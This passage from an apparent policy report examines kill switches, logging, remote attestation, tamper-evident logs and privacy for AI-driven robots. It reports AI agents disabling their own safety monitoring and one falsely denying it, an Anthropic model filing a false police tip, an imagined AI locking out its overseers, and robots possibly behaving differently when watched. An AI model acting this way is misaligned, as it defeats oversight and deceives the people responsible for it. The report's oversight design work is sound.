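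The Regulation also requires that a machine be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software installed, and keep this log for five years after each installation. If a safety system relies on software to make decisions, the machine must record data on those decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can request these records to check that the machine complies. After a disputed stop, the records could help show whether the robot lost its connection, received a command or detected a person.

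### Who should be allowed to use it?

Policymakers have mostly discussed kill switches for AI in data centers. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes them as interventions at different levels, from chips and power supplies to software and networks. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical means to act, who may not be the AI's developer. Interventions range from blocking one network address to disconnecting a whole data center, and broader ones cause more disruption.

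They suggest answering these questions before anyone gives an order: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry out that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

How well a robot can be stopped from a distance depends heavily on where its model runs. If the model runs in a data center, the hosting company can act against a single account. If a faulty model runs onboard 2,000 robots in a fleet of 100,000, the maker needs a list of which robots have it, or it will have to stop the other 98,000 as well. It is also harder to check that an onboard model has stopped, because a robot that has gone silent may instead have moved out of range or be running altered software.

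Lawmakers want kill switches, but it remains unclear who may use one, what it shuts off and when its use is justified (Klaassen and Frazier, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lawfare, 2026).

Robots make it partly easier to decide who may use a stop button, because the people nearby have an obvious claim to it. The owner of a site can reasonably stop any robot on it. It is harder to say when a maker may stop a robot that someone else owns, or when a government may stop thousands that belong to different people.

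In September 2026, the UK government refused to create a broad power of this kind. The proposal would have let a minister switch off data centers or AI systems that posed a significant risk, according to Computer Weekly. The Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to a BBC article cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The Cabinet Office argued that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it.

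That argument is weaker for robots than for software. A cyberattack can reach Leeds from anywhere, but a humanoid has to be in Leeds to knock someone over there, so stopping it locally does protect people. But a minister who could switch off only data centers could not stop a robot with onboard AI. A power to stop robots would have to cover commands and run permissions, which are controlled by the makers, many of whom are abroad.

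### How people could abuse the switch

A switch that can stop every robot in a fleet is an obvious target for hackers. An attacker who stole the key for stop commands could halt a warehouse and demand a ransom. Stealing the key for run permissions would let an attacker keep a dangerous robot running after the maker had withdrawn its permission. To stop robots that depend on permissions, an attacker only has to jam the radio link until their permissions expire.

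Makers can limit the damage an attacker could do through the stop channel by designing it only to stop robots, not to move their arms or change their software. A narrow, encrypted channel would also fit RAND's proposal to let robots accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers. The maker could also require two employees to approve a fleet-wide stop, or stop the robots in batches. But in a real emergency, stopping 1% of the fleet a minute would leave the last robots running for more than an hour and a half.

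The AI should have no access to the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, begins with an imagined AI that changes its servers' passwords to lock out the people trying to stop it. A robot maker can guard against a similar lockout by keeping the signing keys on computers that neither the planner nor the onboard model can reach.

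The maker may also be tempted to use the switch for business reasons. A company that rents out robots understandably wants to stop one when the customer doesn't pay. But if the same switch enforces both payment and safety, customers have a reason to defeat it. A maker could instead withhold new features from customers who owe money and keep the safety stop for danger.

Governments can put pressure on the companies that control the models robots rely on. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The article also summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for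 using it. Any robot in the world that relied on one of the two models for its plans would have lost its planner.

Onboard AI would have protected that robot from the order, unless it also needed a run permission from an American company. Other countries therefore have reason to worry about who issues the permissions, just as US agencies worry about foreign control of robots. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a related argument that British companies should rely less on foreign technology. A British hospital could insist on issuing its own permissions to protect itself from a cut-off ordered abroad, but the maker could then no longer stop a faulty robot if the hospital refused.

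## Who can see what a deployed robot is doing?

If a robot gets its plans from a data center, the company hosting the planner can see what people ask the robot to do and which plans it receives. If all of the robot's AI runs onboard, people elsewhere can see only what the maker set the robot up to upload.

Suppose a home robot spills a pan of hot water on a visitor. The family that owns it will want to know why, and so will the company that built it, the company that supplied its model and perhaps a regulator. What each can find out depends on where the planner ran:

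| Where the planner runs | Model provider | Maker | Owner | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data center | Every request, the images sent with it and the plan returned | The telemetry it set the robot up to send | The robot itself, and whatever its app shows | The provider's and maker's records, on request |
| Owner's on-site server | Nothing, unless the owner shares it | The telemetry that the owner's network lets through | Everything that passes through the server | The owner's records, on request |
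| Onboard | Nothing, unless the robot uploads it | The telemetry it set the robot up to send | The robot itself, and any files it lets the owner open | Whatever the maker or owner kept |

In every row of the table, the regulator depends on someone else's records. The provider may have no records, because a hosting company can delete each request right after answering it, and some customers will insist on that. An on-site server gives the owner the best view of what the robot is doing. That suits a factory with engineers who can read the logs, but the model's provider may never learn that its model failed.

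### What a remote planner misses

In the forecast's example, the planner runs once every ten seconds, and a spill takes about one second. The provider might have a picture of the robot carrying the pan, the plan "carry the pan to the sink" and a picture of a wet floor. It would have no record of what the arm did between the two pictures, because the action layer ran onboard.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* why plans alone are weak evidence of what a robot will do. A robot can plan to pick up a bag of crisps, as its owner wanted, and then crush the bag. It can also produce a sensible plan and then act against it, which makes oversight harder because the plan would reassure anyone who read it.

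A provider that also computes the robot's movements has a far better record, to which new images and a new action chunk are added several times a second. But the forecast gives this arrangement only a 5% chance of being the most common in homes in 2033.

A provider that runs the AI in a data center sees many robots at once. If one customer told 50 robots to try the door handles of parked cars, the provider could notice the pattern. With onboard models, the evidence would be split among the 50 robots.

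### How much data would a record take?

Three cameras produce about 43 GB of compressed video over an eight-hour day at a combined 12 megabits a second, the rate in Pohland and colleagues' tests.

A record of movements is much smaller. π0.5 outputs up to 19 numbers per time step and 50 steps a second. At two bytes per number, and with the measured positions stored alongside the targets, a day takes:

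19 × 2 bytes × 2 × 50 × 28,800 s = 109 MB

A plan every ten seconds adds 2,880 short entries. At 100 bytes each, including the time and the model version, they take up 0.3 MB. The table assumes that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month and that the maker keeps each day's data for 30 days.

| Record | Size of one day | Storage cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 43 GB | $26 a month |
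| One small picture per camera every 10 seconds | 132 MB | 8 cents a month |
| Movements, 50 times a second | 109 MB | 7 cents a month |
| Plans and model versions | 0.3 MB | Far less than a cent |

Many home connections could upload all of a robot's video while the robot is idle. The bigger problems are that a family may not want a company to have the video and that nobody has time to watch it.

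The movement record is about 400 times smaller than the video. It would show whether the gripper loosened or the arm jerked, but not that a cat ran under the robot's feet.

### Recorders, samples and onboard checks

An event recorder fills that gap by keeping only the video around an incident. Cars have similar devices, which save a few seconds of data such as speed and braking when they detect a crash. A robot could hold the last 30 seconds of video in memory and overwrite it continuously. After a fall, a sudden force or an emergency stop, it would save those 30 seconds and the next 30, which together take 90 MB.

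This works for the spilled water, but some dangerous acts involve no jolt. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of handing uncut blueberries to a one-year-old and mixing bleach with ammonia. The robot's movements would look normal in both cases, so the recorder would save nothing.

Random sampling doesn't depend on a trigger. If a robot uploads a random 1% of its working minutes, the chance of recording a mistake at least once is:

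chance = 1 − 0.99^(number of times the robot makes the mistake)

If a single robot made the same brief mistake once a day, it would take 69 days for the chance that the maker had recorded it to reach 50%. If 10,000 robots had that fault, the maker would get about 100 recordings of it on the first day. Sampling therefore works well for finding a fault in a new model version, but poorly for finding one robot that a hacker has altered.

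The third option is a second, smaller model on the robot that checks each plan against the camera images and uploads only what looks dangerous. It might recognise the bleach and the ammonia. False alarms limit how sensitive it can be. If it wrongly flagged one subtask in 1,000, a fleet of 10,000 robots each doing 2,880 subtasks a day would send 28,800 clips a day. At a minute per clip, reviewing them would take 480 hours, or 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The checker also uses some of the robot's limited memory bandwidth, and if it shares a base model with the planner, it may make the same mistakes.

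A maker can combine these options. Recording every plan and movement costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to do that continuously and save video only for incidents, flagged plans and a small random sample.

### Can anyone trust the log?

After an accident, the maker may want to remove an embarrassing entry, and so may an owner who has modified the robot. A signed log makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash, a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file and that comes out differently if anyone changes the file. Each entry's hash also covers the one before it:

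hash of entry n = hash(entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

Each hash in the robot's log is computed from the new entry and the previous hash, so editing an old entry changes every later hash. The robot signs its newest hash once an hour and sends it to an independent party, which takes about 100 bytes. The entries themselves can stay on the robot. If an investigator later needs them, the stored hashes will show whether anyone has altered entries made before the last upload. But the hashes can't show whether the entries were true when they were recorded, and a hacker who controlled the logging software could make the robot record false ones.

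An investigator also needs to know which model was running. Engineers call the usual proof remote attestation, and it works in four steps:

1. As the robot starts up, a secure chip calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads, including the model's weights.
2. The inspector's computer sends the robot a random number, so that the robot can't reuse an old answer.
3. The secure chip signs the hashes and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
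4. The inspector compares the hashes with a list of versions that the maker has registered.

Attestation is useful for remote models too. Without it, a factory that has tested a hosted model can't tell whether the provider has since replaced it. Processors that support attestation can supply the same kind of proof from the provider's data center.

A matching hash identifies the file, but people still have to test how the model behaves. The hashes should also cover the maker's standing instructions to the model, because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions. Robots that keep learning after they are sold are harder to check this way, since each update produces a new hash that isn't on anyone's list.

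### What Unitree's robots send to outside servers

Published security research suggests that a robot's maker may see more than its owner realises. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that a Unitree G1 humanoid kept a connection open to outside servers and sent them detailed information about its state without notifying the user or getting explicit consent.

There is good evidence that this G1 sent out status data, but no confirmation that it sent audio or video. Mayoral-Vilches' abstract lists audio and visual data among the information transmitted, but a companion paper, *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), says the limited inspection couldn't confirm that recordings left the robot. The companion paper does document status reports every five minutes and finds that the robot captured sound continuously. Mayoral-Vilches works for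 Alias Robotics, a robot security company with an interest in finding problems, and Unitree may have changed its software since September 2025.

The problem affects more than one model. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (2026) covers three consumer robots, all of which appeared to send more personal data than they needed to function. It also reports location data sent unencrypted and a mobile data connection that bypassed the owner's Wi-Fi and had no documented way to turn it off.

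That mobile connection bypasses the owner's Wi-Fi router, where the owner can normally see the size and timing of a robot's messages even though encryption hides their content. An owner could easily spot a robot that was supposed to send only a short log but uploaded 40 GB a day over Wi-Fi.

Other people can use the same clues. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security and privacy, describes studies in which traffic patterns revealed a robot vacuum's cleaning times, the household's routines and the movements of industrial robots. A robot with onboard AI could still reveal when a family is at home if it uploaded its log after each chore. Uploading a fixed-size file at the same time every night would avoid this.

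### The AI Act's logs, and the gaps around them

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to identify dangerous situations and significant changes to the system. It doesn't require continuous video. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Machinery Regulation's logging rules apply from January 2027.

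The Act requires providers, and businesses that use a high-risk system, to keep these logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. A family using a robot at home has no such duty, because the Act excludes personal use. So if a home robot stores its log onboard and uploads nothing, the Act may not require anyone to keep it. This is less likely with a hosted planner, because its logs are created on the provider's computers.

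In *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps like this in US, EU and UK policy. They concluded that rules written for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't cover all the risks from robots that use modern AI.

Two of the gaps that Perlo and colleagues identify make monitoring more important. The first is that existing rules suit highly autonomous, continuously learning robots badly, because these robots are hard to assess with regulators' safety-testing methods. A certificate issued at the time of sale may describe a model that the robot no longer runs. The second is that it is unclear who is liable when an autonomous robot hurts someone. Perlo and colleagues add that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules overlap, so a maker may struggle to work out which duties apply.

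Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification as well as clearer liability. Both would work better with the records described here, because a court can't divide blame among a gripper, a model and a late message without a record of each. Their policy analysis leaves out China, which has moved fastest on identifying robots.

### China's identity code for humanoids

In May 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a registry that gives each humanoid robot a 29-digit code. Two digits identify the country, four the manufacturer, six the model and 17 the individual robot (CGTN, 2026). By then more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 robots. Passers-by can scan a robot's code with a phone to see who made it and when, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

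CGTN describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access". That probably overstates the legal position, because Guangming Daily reports that only group standards existed at the time, which come from industry bodies and are usually voluntary. Mandatory national standards were still being prepared.

The registry's rules do cover changes after sale. Xinhua reports that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. If the onboard computer counts as a key part, fitting a faster one would leave a record, helping a regulator track what robots can run.

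Reports differ on how much the registry reveals about a robot at work. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes a live record of joint wear, battery condition, movement precision and work environments. The accounts from Xinhua, CGTN and Guangming Daily focus on registration, maintenance, recalls and recycling, and don't mention live joint readings. It is safer to assume that the code identifies a robot but doesn't record what it does. After the spill, it would identify the robot and help the maker recall others like it, but it wouldn't show why the pan tipped.

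The ministry's plan for nine mandatory humanoid standards would make such rules binding. MIIT's notice of 2 December, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on proposals to start writing the standards, so no requirements are finished yet. An earlier draft guideline called for common rules on identifiers, as part of at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

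Xinhua reports that, besides the tamper-proof identifier, the planned ethics standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within a time limit and irreversible destruction of all data when the robot is scrapped. Stan lists a standard on sensitive personal data alongside the one on data recording. The people who write those two standards will have to decide how much a robot may record in a home.

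### Safety records and privacy

A record detailed enough to explain an accident also shows how a family lives. The conflict is sharpest for care robots. Automatic privacy protection might switch off the cameras in a bathroom, where a robot is most likely to drop someone as it helps them out of the bath.

Stored recordings are also a target for attackers. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) examines what could happen if an EU proposal for scanning private messages were extended to robots. It warns that attackers could use the data companies would be forced to collect to learn about people, and then to manipulate or take over their robots. Monitoring meant to make robots safer could therefore make them more dangerous. Perlo and colleagues also worry that officials or employees with access to robots' data could track people around the clock.

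Keeping the record on the robot avoids much of this. The robot could encrypt its video, delete it after a week and upload only the hourly hash. After an accident, the owner and an investigator could each supply half of the key that unlocks the relevant minute. But a fire or a thief could destroy the only copy. An owner who caused the accident could also refuse to supply their half of the key, so the law would need a way to compel them.

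People in the same home also need protection from each other. An owner who can read the whole log can see what a partner, a lodger or a babysitter asked the robot to do. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles, argues that a humanoid should keep each user's information from the others. It also proposes that makers should disclose at least which personal data they store on and off the robot, how long they keep it, whether they train models on it and how they protect it. The owner of that G1 could not have found out which personal data was stored on and off the robot without taking its software apart.

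### What has monitoring caught so far?

Robot makers have published very little about what their monitoring has caught. Outside researchers found the data the G1 was sending, and anyone in San Francisco could see the stalled Waymo cars.

Companies that run software agents have disclosed more, and their experience is mixed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

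Both lessons probably apply to robots. Having a record doesn't mean anyone will read it in time, and two months is far too long if a robot is handling hot water. The second case is a reason to run the logging software on a separate computer that the robot's model can't change.

The rate at which companies catch misbehaving software agents is a much weaker guide to robots. A software agent works through text and commands, which another program can search, and it usually runs on computers that its developer controls. A robot's log is mostly joint positions, and deciding whether a movement was dangerous may require knowing, for example, that a cup was hot. But people nearby can see a robot, and physical damage, such as a broken cup, remains for someone to find.

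Makers could measure their own detection rate by staging incidents. Suppose a company arranged 100 harmless mistakes in robots at work, such as carrying an empty pan at a dangerous angle, and its monitors caught 90. The true detection rate for mistakes of that kind would probably lie between about 82% and 95%. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot might learn to behave differently when people are watching. They don't claim that anyone has seen a home robot do this, but the possibility is a good reason to stage some of the tests when no people are in the room.
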